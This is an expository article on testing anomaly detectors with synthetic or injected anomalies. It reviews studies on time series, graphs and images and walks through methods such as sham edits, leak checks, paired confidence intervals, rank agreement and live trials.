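
Lan, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained a transformer called TimeRCD on 2.5 billion synthetic readings. Their generator builds each series by adding together a trend, a repeating pattern and noise, and can link channels so that one influences another after a delay. It then inserts more than 20 kinds of anomaly, including spikes, level shifts and cycles with the wrong frequency.

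The generator labels each shape according to the series it appears in. A square wave is normal in a series made of square waves but an anomaly in a series made of spikes. The network therefore has to compare each stretch with the rest of its series, because it can't succeed by memorising what anomalies look like.

Lan and colleagues tested TimeRCD without further training on 16 datasets from TSB-AD, using four metrics, for a total of 64 comparisons. TimeRCD came first in 38 of them against five other pre-trained models and a simple rule based on local variance. It came first in just over half against eight detectors fitted separately to each dataset.

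Some of these datasets are synthetic too. Measured by VUS-PR, TimeRCD beat all eight fitted detectors on Yahoo, UCR and MGAB, whose anomalies are mostly or entirely artificial. It also beat all eight on 6 of the other 13 datasets, one of which (TODS) is synthetic. That is still a good result for a detector competing without any training on these datasets against eight that were trained on them.

The researchers also trained smaller versions on 350 million readings each to compare kinds of training data. DADA is an earlier pre-trained detector with its own method of injecting anomalies.

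| Training series | Injection recipe | F1 | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TimeRCD's | 0.523 | 0.478 |
| Synthetic | DADA's | 0.462 | 0.487 |
| Recorded | DADA's | 0.062 | 0.102 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that high-quality synthetic data is necessary, but the comparison includes no recorded series with real, labelled anomalies. The recorded series it does include came from a forecasting archive, where unnoticed anomalies would count as normal. The scores in the last row are also low enough to suggest that training went wrong. The averages are weighted, and if the weights follow the number of series, Yahoo and UCR make up 70% of the total.

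The exact labels seem to provide much of the benefit of synthetic data. The network's VUS-PR on UCR was 0.03 when it learned only to fill in hidden parts of the synthetic series, 0.06 when it learned only from the anomaly labels, and 0.34 when it learned from both.

TimeRCD has trouble when anomalies are common. About 9% of readings in the Stock dataset are anomalous, and the network can mistake them for part of the normal pattern. Its VUS-PR on that dataset was 0.73, compared with 0.995 for DADA.

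### Do graph detectors need real training data?

A generalist graph detector trains on several graphs and then scores new ones without retraining. *Is Real-World Training Data Necessary for Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) introduces AG-FORGE, which generates training graphs for such detectors. It combines four kinds of link structure with three kinds of attribute. Its anomalies include dense groups of nodes, many nodes linked to the same few targets, nodes with blank attributes and nodes whose links are scattered across communities. A difficulty setting controls how well the anomalies blend in.

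The researchers trained four existing detectors on these graphs and compared them with the same detectors trained on established benchmark graphs. For the benchmark-trained detectors, they split 14 graphs into two groups, trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped the groups. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the 14 graphs, calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Trained on benchmark graphs | Trained on AG-FORGE |
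|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| UNPrompt | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| IA-GGAD | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| ReFi-GAD | 0.812 | 0.816 |

The averages are nearly identical. However, many of the "real-world" benchmark graphs appear to contain injected anomalies. The anomalies in Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Flickr are usually injected, and the counts here (150, 150, 600 and 450) fit the standard procedure. BlogCatalog, Photo and CS have similarly round counts, which suggests that their anomalies were injected too. Much of the comparison is therefore between two kinds of injected training data.

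Three graphs with organic anomalies, Weibo, Questions and Reddit, give better evidence. Switching to synthetic training graphs changed each detector's ROC-AUC on them by less than 0.014, so synthetic training was about as good as the usual alternative. However, three of the four detectors scored below 0.60 on both Questions and Reddit with either kind of training, and the fourth did no better.

Liu and colleagues also designed a larger detector, TS-GGAD, which had the best ROC-AUC on all 14 graphs and averaged 0.866. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TS-GGAD trained on benchmark graphs, so the improvement could come from the detector's design rather than its training data. TS-GGAD scored 0.96 to 0.98 on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, but about 0.64 on Reddit and 0.65 on Questions.

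TS-GGAD also needs labelled nodes from each new graph, 30 by default. One of its inputs is a node's degree, so on a graph with injected cliques, it could learn from those labels that high-degree nodes are anomalous.

### Choosing a detector with injected anomalies

In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had a language model write a short detection program and revise it about 100 times in an hour. Each version was scored on how well it found synthetic anomalies injected into a held-out slice of the training data. The search used no real anomaly labels, and the version with the highest score went on to the final tests.

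The best search, run with the model Claude Opus 4.8, produced one program for single-channel series and one for multichannel series. Both describe the rhythms in short windows and measure how far each description is from those of normal windows. They had the highest VUS-PR on nine of the same 16 TSB-AD datasets, compared with three for TimeRCD. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Programs chosen on injected anomalies | TimeRCD | Best of eight other detectors |
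|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (mostly synthetic) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| UCR (mostly injected) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| IOPS (computer operations) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| SWaT (water plant, staged) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Only two of the programs' nine wins came on Yahoo, UCR, MGAB or TODS, so their lead does not depend on artificial test anomalies. The programs also did well on a second benchmark, TAB, though k-means scored higher on precision-based metrics for TAB's single-channel series.

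It probably helped the search that the normal data was recorded and came from the same series as the later tests. It probably also helped that the injected anomalies included frozen sensors, misplaced patterns and cycles of the wrong length, so a program that only looked for extreme values could not score well. The language model may have helped just as much, since it could draw on published methods and propose sensible candidates from the start.

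Berghaus repeated the search with two other language models and with a different search method, keeping the synthetic score the same. Each winner had the best synthetic score in its own search, but on single-channel TSB-AD series the other three did far worse than the Opus program. On multichannel series, the program by GPT 5.6 Terra was slightly ahead. A high synthetic score therefore does not guarantee good results elsewhere. The poor results may come from the searches rather than the score, because the score only ranks the programs that a search produces. Comparing synthetic and real scores across all the candidates would test this directly.

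Synthetic scores also don't help in choosing a detector if every candidate scores almost perfectly. Their reliability depends on the kind of anomaly too. In Steinbuss and Böhm's tests, detectors ranked in roughly the same order on synthetic global anomalies as on real anomalies, but in a different order on synthetic local ones.

### Testing one ability

Injecting anomalies is most useful for answering narrow questions, such as how small a shift in a sensor's readings a detector can find. The tester adds shifts of different sizes to normal data and records how often the detector raises an alarm.

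Suppose the noise is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. One detector averages the 25 readings in a window, and another looks for a single high value among them. Each has a threshold that gives a false alarm in 0.135% of normal windows.

| What the tester adds | Averaging detector | Single-reading detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.6 in all readings | 50% | 1% |
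| Shift of 1 in all readings | 98% | 5% |
| Shift of 2 in all readings | over 99.9% | 54% |
| Spike of 6 in one reading | 4% | 98% |

An operator who needs to catch a shift of 1 can reject the single-reading detector because it fails the test for that shift. The averaging detector passes, but it would miss nearly all the spikes. Failing a synthetic test can therefore rule out a detector for a particular job, but passing shows only that it can find the tested anomaly under the test's conditions.

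Even when a detector fails a synthetic test, the result needs checking. If no detector can find the anomaly, the test may be impossible, as some of the graph tests without the norm leak seem to have been. Wenig and colleagues avoided this problem with CoMuT, where multichannel k-means succeeded and the single-channel version failed, so the anomalies were detectable. The synthetic changes may also be harsher than any the detector would meet in use. RD4AD performed very badly on artificially altered factory images but well under real changes in lighting and camera angle.

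Training data can also make such a test unreliable. Lan and colleagues made one test set with only brief, local anomalies and another with only disruptions of long-term patterns. On the second, TimeRCD had a VUS-PR of 0.88, while six other pre-trained models scored at most 0.17. TimeRCD's score shows that the anomalies were detectable, so the other models' low scores are informative. But the test series came from the same generator as TimeRCD's training data, so its own score may be partly due to training on similar data.

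### Estimating performance in use

To predict how many faults a detector will catch, an operator needs to know how common each kind of fault is. For example, detector A might find 95% of spikes and 20% of slow drifts, while detector B finds 70% of spikes and 60% of drifts.

| Detector | Recall on a benchmark with 80% spikes | Recall in a plant with 40% spikes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.64 |

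The benchmark measured both detectors' abilities correctly but still favoured the wrong one for this plant. Injection can measure recall for each kind of fault if the injected faults resemble the real ones, but how common each kind is has to come from incident records. If 30% of the plant's faults are of kinds nobody thought to inject, B's overall recall could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75.

The false-alarm rate has to be measured on recorded normal data, preferably from the system where the detector will run. The DARPA evaluations had many realistic attacks but still gave misleading results because the normal traffic was too regular.

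### What separates the successes from the failures?

The successful studies checked their results on anomalies that did not come from the generator, and their synthetic data was too varied for one shortcut to work. These two features explain their success better than realism does, because uniformly random points helped the plain classifier even though they do not resemble any real fault.

DeepSAD, a hypersphere detector that can also learn from labelled anomalies, is a counterexample to the second half of this explanation. It had the same kind of random training points and the same tests as the plain classifier, but the points improved its results on only 9 of the 24 unseen kinds of anomaly and 2 of the 7 known ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* suggests that the random points diluted what DeepSAD learned from the labelled anomalies. Only the independent test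 revealed that varied synthetic data can harm one detector even when it helps another.

AG-FORGE did not produce the 14 test graphs in the graph study, but a test set made by other people is still not fully independent if they injected similar anomalies. One of AG-FORGE's anomaly types is a dense group of nodes, much like the cliques that the standard recipe adds to Cora.

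## How can one test whether a reported gain is real?

When a paper or a vendor reports that a new detector beats an older one, the nine steps below help show whether the gain is likely to hold on real anomalies. They run roughly from least to most effort. A reader can do the first few with only the dataset, a reviewer can ask the authors for the middle ones, and a buyer can carry out the last.

| Step | Warning sign | What it cannot show |
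|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace where the anomalies came from and plot some | Nobody knows who labelled them, or identical events have different labels | Traces too subtle to see |
| 2. Run trivial baselines | A very simple rule does about as well as the new detector | That the test is hard, if the rules fail |
| 3. Predict the labels from features that should not matter | The prediction is clearly better than chance | Leaks in features that nobody checked |
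| 4. Edit normal items without making them anomalous | The detector flags them far more often than untouched items | Traces of how the designer chose what to edit |
| 5. Vary the injection recipe | The gain appears at only one setting | Traces common to all the versions |
| 6. Report injected and organic results separately | The gain is confined to injected anomalies | Why the results differ |
| 7. Tune old and new methods equally | The gain shrinks when the old method gets the same search | How either would do with other settings |
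| 8. Test at the expected prevalence | Each real anomaly comes with an unmanageable number of false alarms | What happens if the normal data changes |
| 9. Run a trial on live data | Experts reject most of the new detector's alarms, or the old one finds the same faults | How many anomalies both detectors missed |

### Tracing and plotting the anomalies

The documentation or the injection code usually shows whether the anomalies occurred naturally or someone created them. A column containing the word "fraud" is not enough to tell. When Ding and colleagues searched web tables for such words, 2,907 candidate datasets passed the automatic filters. On inspection, only 1,300 were related to anomaly detection, and 510 of those were duplicates.

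Wu and Keogh complain that many papers on time series plot few or none of the series they test on. In one Yahoo series, they found two almost identical one-point drops, only one of which was labeled. Plotting the two stretches over each other shows how similar they are. When a dataset has many such labeling errors, a perfect F1 is a reason to suspect a mistake, because a good detector would disagree with the wrong labels.

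Tables and graphs are harder to plot, but a list of twenty anomalous items next to twenty normal ones can serve the same purpose.

### Simple rules and irrelevant features

Suitable baselines include the one-line rule for time series, the degree-and-norm score for graphs, the quantile rule for tables, and random scores for any kind of data. For an industrial plant, an obvious baseline is the limit alarm, which goes off when a sensor reading leaves its permitted range.

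In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested a limit alarm and 11 detectors on recordings from a sodium test loop, a facility for studying heat and flow in liquid sodium. Blakely edited the recordings to imitate nine kinds of cyberattack at four levels of severity. The limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the three lower levels and 11% at the highest. At the second level, however, the best of four classical detectors flagged practically every disturbed reading for seven of the nine attacks, so the limit alarm's low detection rate doesn't mean the test is hard.

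Step 3 is to check for leaks that no standard baseline covers. The tester trains a simple classifier to predict the labels using only features that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the records, missing values or the number of decimals. Its ROC-AUC should be close to 0.5 on records it did not train on. For example, if a designer creates unusual payments by multiplying real amounts by 7.3, a payment of 84.99 becomes 620.427, and the classifier can identify it by its third decimal.

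Recorded data can have this problem too. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes the effect of packing, which compresses or encrypts a program file. Both honest developers and criminals pack files, but in the usual training collections far more of the malicious files than the harmless ones are packed. A classifier may therefore learn to recognise packing instead of harmful behaviour.

A benchmark designer can prevent some leaks. *Towards Anomaly Detection on Relational Data* (2026) selects items to edit that are as active as the normal ones, and replaces values without adding or deleting rows. This rules out leaks through activity levels and row counts, but the replaced values can still stand out.

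A feature can predict the label without being a leak. Card fraud, for example, may really be more common at night. Someone who knows the application has to judge whether the connection would exist outside the benchmark.

### Sham edits

A sham edit puts a normal item through the same editing process as the anomalies but leaves it normal, like a placebo in a drug trial. In the UCR archive's footstep series, the anomaly is a left step that replaces a right one. The sham version would use the same code to insert another ordinary right step. A detector that flags this step is reacting to the join between the inserted step and the original data.

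Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 1% of untouched normal items. If it flags 80% of the injected anomalies and 60% of the sham edits, traces of editing could account for most of its success. If it flags only 2% of the sham edits, those traces probably explain very little of its success.

The clearest published examples come from the detection of manipulated images. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), Yermakov, Cech and colleagues took frames from 178 real videos, brightened the face by 10% and pasted it back. They also adjusted the brightness of the unedited frames so that a detector could not succeed by measuring brightness alone. A leading detector of fake faces still separated the edited frames from the unedited ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.96, although every face was real. When the researchers blurred the edge of the pasted area, they had to brighten the face by about 60%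 for the detector to do as well.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, passed real photographs through an image generator's autoencoder without generating any new content. A detector classified 91% of them as fake. Replacing all the generated content in an edited picture with real content changed the share classified as fake by only about one percentage point. The researchers varied the content, the background and the seam between them separately, which showed that the detector was responding to the processing of the background.

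In an older example, *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) applied the same packing program to harmless and malicious test files. Packing did not change what the files did, so a classifier that started to flag the harmless ones would have learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

All three examples involve classifiers trained to recognise fakes or malware. The argument for using sham edits in time series, tables and graphs is by analogy with these examples.

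A detector that looks for seams can be useful in practice, because people who make fake faces often paste them into real pictures too. Yermakov and colleagues found that adding pictures with pasted-in real faces to the training data and labelling them as fake raised the average ROC-AUC on 15 test collections from 0.893 to 0.911. Labelling the same kind of picture as real lowered it to 0.828. A scratch on a factory part has no such seam, so looking for seams would not help detect it.

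Sham edits can also miss a leak caused by how the edit is chosen. For example, a sham swap with one random, similar node would not reveal the norm leak in the standard graph recipe. A better sham would still pick the most distant of 50 candidates, but would draw all 50 from papers on the same topic.

### Varying the injection recipe

Changes in severity are the easiest to interpret, because a bigger disturbance should normally be easier to find. In Blakely's tests on the sodium loop, average detection rose from the mildest to the most severe level for nine of the 11 detectors and stayed flat for the other two. A detector that does equally well at every severity may be reacting to the editing itself.

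How quickly an anomaly develops can also affect whether a detector finds it. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) reports that, on a surgical robot used in research, detectors could find a deviation of less than a millimetre when it happened in one step, but could miss the same deviation when it was spread over a longer period.

Testing a detector on different kinds of anomaly can show what it measures. One of Blakely's detectors looks for changes from one reading to the next. It had a perfect ROC-AUC on four of the attacks on the plant, but exactly 0.5 on an attack that shifts a sensor by a constant amount, which leaves the differences between readings unchanged. It did even worse, at about 0.44, on sensors frozen at an abnormal value, because a frozen sensor changes less than a healthy one and was therefore scored as especially normal.

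A tester can also vary the normal data. Wu and Keogh added noise to a one-minute heartbeat recording with one obvious abnormal beat. A deep detector and a much older distance method had both given that beat their highest score in the original recording, but only the older method still did after the noise was added.

Some variations produce nothing that a detector could reasonably find. *How to spot outliers* left two of its eight edits out of one dataset, daily profits and losses, because sudden zeros and wrong scales looked just like the data's natural behaviour. Dropping such cases is sensible, but it should happen before anyone sees the scores. A gain can also disappear because the new anomalies are undetectable, as Perosino and colleagues found when they removed the norm leak.

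### Separate results and paired intervals

Suppose a new graph detector gains 6 points of AUPRC on nine injected datasets and 0.5 points on eight organic ones. The average over all 17 is 3.4 points, which describes neither group. Perosino and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two groups separately and splitting the injected anomalies by type.

The table gives invented scores, in points, for the eight organic datasets.

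| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 12 | 85 | 40 | 63 | 9 | 71 | 28 | 52 | 45.0 |
| New detector | 17 | 87 | 41 | 64 | 9 | 70 | 27 | 49 | 45.5 |
| Gain | +5 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +0.5 |

A paired comparison uses the last row, so it doesn't matter that some datasets are much harder than others. The gains have a standard deviation of 2.39, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is

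0.5 ± 2.36 × 2.39/√8 = 0.5 ± 2.0

or −1.5 to 2.5. (The factor 2.36 comes from the t-distribution for eight datasets.) If one ignored the pairing and compared the two averages as if they came from unrelated datasets, the interval would run from about −29 to 30.

Ding and colleagues use a paired permutation test. It swaps the two detectors' scores on some of the datasets and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. In this example, that happens in 69% of the 256 possible combinations of swaps, so the gain of 0.5 could easily be chance.

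This result still does not show that the new detector brings no gain on organic anomalies. The interval contains zero, but it also contains 2, which might be a worthwhile gain. Lyu makes the same distinction when comparing metrics, where failing to establish a difference did not show that there was none.

To show that two detectors are practically equal, one has to decide in advance what size of gain would be too small to matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. This interval lies within a margin of 3 points but not within a margin of 1 point, and narrowing it to ±1 would take about four times as many datasets.

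The interval makes an organic gain of 6 points very unlikely. Comparing the two groups directly also requires the uncertainty of the injected gain. If the injected gain's interval is 4 to 8 points and the two groups are independent, the gains differ by 5.5 points, with an interval of about 2.7 to 8.3. That supports a real difference between the groups, but injection may not be the cause, because the datasets may differ in other ways.

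Such an interval treats the datasets as a random sample of the problems that matter, which they rarely are. One unusual dataset can also have a large influence. Without dataset 1, the average gain falls from 0.5 to −0.1.

Results also vary within a dataset. On the organic datasets in Perosino and colleagues' study, the choice of labelled nodes generally accounted for 53–79% of the variation in AUPRC and the oversampling strategy for 3–16%, though Weibo was an exception for three detectors. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing datasets at random with replacement and then drawing repetitions within each one. For the organic gains, these intervals extended 0.7 to 2.3 points on either side of the average. Confirming a gain of one or two points would therefore require more datasets or repetitions. For rankings of tabular detectors, Klüttermann and colleagues recommend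 at least 200 datasets.

### Rank agreement

Anyone choosing between detectors needs to know whether synthetic and real data rank them in the same order. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats the same ranking as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark, even if the scores differ.

Kendall's tau measures agreement by going through every pair of detectors. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings and D pairs have opposite orders, then for n detectors without ties

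τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose five detectors rank A, B, C, D, E on synthetic data and C, A, E, B, D on real data. Of the ten pairs of detectors, six are in the same order in both rankings (AB, AD, AE, BD, CD and CE) and four are not (AC, BC, BE and DE), so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

A Kendall's tau of 0.2 between two rankings of five detectors is very weak agreement, since two random rankings have a tau at least that high about 41% of the time. With so few detectors, even a moderately high tau is weak evidence, and only 0.8 or 1 would be surprising, because random rankings reach 0.8 or more about 4% of the time.

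Blakely compared ten detectors on the sodium loop and on the Tennessee Eastman simulator of a chemical plant, using seven kinds of attack that could be imitated on both. The attacks were synthetic on both, so the comparison mainly concerns the normal data. For some attacks, detection rates differed greatly between the two. With false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, the better of two neural networks flagged all the readings affected by sensor drift at the second severity level on the simulator, but only 10% of them on the loop.

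The ranking carried over better. A version of tau that allows for ties was 0.54, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.67, and about 22% of the pairs had opposite orders. But the result depends on how one combines the attacks and severity levels. At the second severity level alone, the average tau over five false-alarm rates was only 0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

Blakely also compared rankings for different attacks on the same system. These comparisons provide a baseline, because a low tau between synthetic and real data means little if two real datasets disagree as much. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the median tau between two attacks was 0.42 on the loop and 0.48 on the simulator. For the same attack on both systems, it was 0.60. Changing the attack reordered the detectors more than changing the system did, which is a reason to match the kind of anomaly carefully.

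Two rankings can also have a high tau but different top detectors, and a buyer cares most about the top detector. The metrics that Lyu recommends often ranked different detectors first, even though the average tau between them was 0.78.

### Equal tuning

Both methods should get the same number of settings to try, the same labels and similar computing time, and nobody should use the test results to choose settings. Klüttermann and colleagues found that drawing at most eight benchmark set-ups at random was enough to put any competitive detector first, although the weakest of their seven detectors never came first in 1,016 set-ups.

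Perosino and colleagues tuned the older tree-based detectors properly, which cut the gain from oversampling by about half or more. Ding and colleagues averaged each classical or deep detector's results over several settings. Averaging removes the advantage of a lucky choice, but it can make a method look bad by including settings that nobody would use.

Using one fixed setting everywhere is not neutral either. One of Blakely's settings selects 30 channels, which is more than half of the simulator's 53 but about a fifth of the loop's 143.

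### Alarms at the expected prevalence

If anomalies are more common in a benchmark than in use, precision will look better than it will be in use. Deleting anomalies from the test set until the prevalence is right corrects this but leaves very few to test on. It is usually better to measure recall on all the anomalies and the false-alarm rate on all the normal items, then calculate precision for the prevalence expected in use. If that prevalence is unknown, the calculation should cover a range of plausible values.

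Operators can judge the number of false alarms per day more easily than a false-alarm rate. Blakely's detectors could make a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% means about 29. Some detectors decide less often, so they raise fewer false alarms per day at the same false-alarm rate.

Limiting the number of alarms can reverse a conclusion. In the surgical-robot tests, the injection pattern that was easiest to detect by a threshold-free score sometimes could not be reliably detected at any size once the researchers set such a limit.

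### Biased or missing organic labels

Organic labels also need checking. Investigators may have found the labelled cases with an older system, which penalizes a new detector for finding different ones. Selection by the benchmark's makers can have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues kept a dataset only if a random forest trained on its labels could separate the anomalies with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.60. This removes datasets where detection is probably hopeless, but it may also remove real problems whose anomalies are hard to detect.

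Missing labels are common when researchers inject anomalies into real records. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) edited individual entries in companies' ledgers and left all other fields unchanged. Genuine anomalies in the ledgers had no labels and counted as normal, so the measured precision was a lower bound and recall covered only the injected anomalies.

A lower bound can still rank detectors wrongly. Suppose two detectors raise 50 alarms each.

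| Detector | Injected anomalies | Unlabelled real anomalies | False alarms | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| B | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

The benchmark favours detector B because detector A finds real anomalies that the benchmark counts as false alarms. To correct for this, experts can examine a sample of each detector's supposed false alarms without knowing which detector raised them.

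### When no organic anomalies exist

A new factory or financial system may have no confirmed anomalies. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) proposes choosing a detector using a small set of normal images. The method turns some of them into synthetic anomalies by pasting patches or changing their style, then selects the detector that best separates these from the normal images.

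Such a choice is more convincing if the same detector performs best with several unrelated injection methods and the sham edits cause few alarms. Realistic-looking anomalies are not enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that standard measures of image quality were poor guides to detection. Where it is safe, engineers can also stage a few real faults.

Researchers can still measure the false-alarm rate on recorded normal data, but they can't measure recall on real faults. They can therefore justify only narrow claims, such as "finds a frozen sensor within ten minutes". The advice to combine these methods is based on reasoning, as is the hope that agreement between them will carry over to real faults.

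### A trial on live data

In a live trial, both detectors run on the same incoming data, with settings fixed beforehand and thresholds that allow each the same number of alarms. Experts then judge the alarms in mixed order, without knowing which detector raised them. Including a few items chosen at random from the data among the alarms helps show whether the experts are too ready to see faults.

Experts assign the labels after the detectors raise their alarms, because nobody can list every anomaly in advance. The New York taxi labels, for example, omit street protests. The experts should use evidence that the detectors did not have, such as maintenance records or a customer's reply. They should also record any action that follows an alarm, because a repair can prevent the failure that would have confirmed it.

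Such trials are slow when faults are rare. Suppose ten faults occur, of which the new detector finds nine and the old one seven, with six found by both. The detectors differ on only four faults, three found by the new one alone and one by the old one alone. Two equally good detectors would split four such faults at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time.

Missed anomalies are a bigger difficulty. Suppose two detectors together find 50 anomalies and leave 100,000 items unflagged. If experts check 300 of the unflagged items at random and find no anomalies, up to about 1% of the unflagged items, or 1,000, could still be anomalies. The detectors' combined recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Checking the items that scored just below the threshold will usually uncover more misses, and later incident reports may add others.

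The argument for this last step rests mainly on reasoning. Even Blakely's study, which used recordings from a working facility, tested detectors offline on synthetic attacks and set thresholds using the detectors' training data. A buyer can first count false alarms in a trial lasting days, then keep both detectors running until enough faults have occurred to compare what they find.
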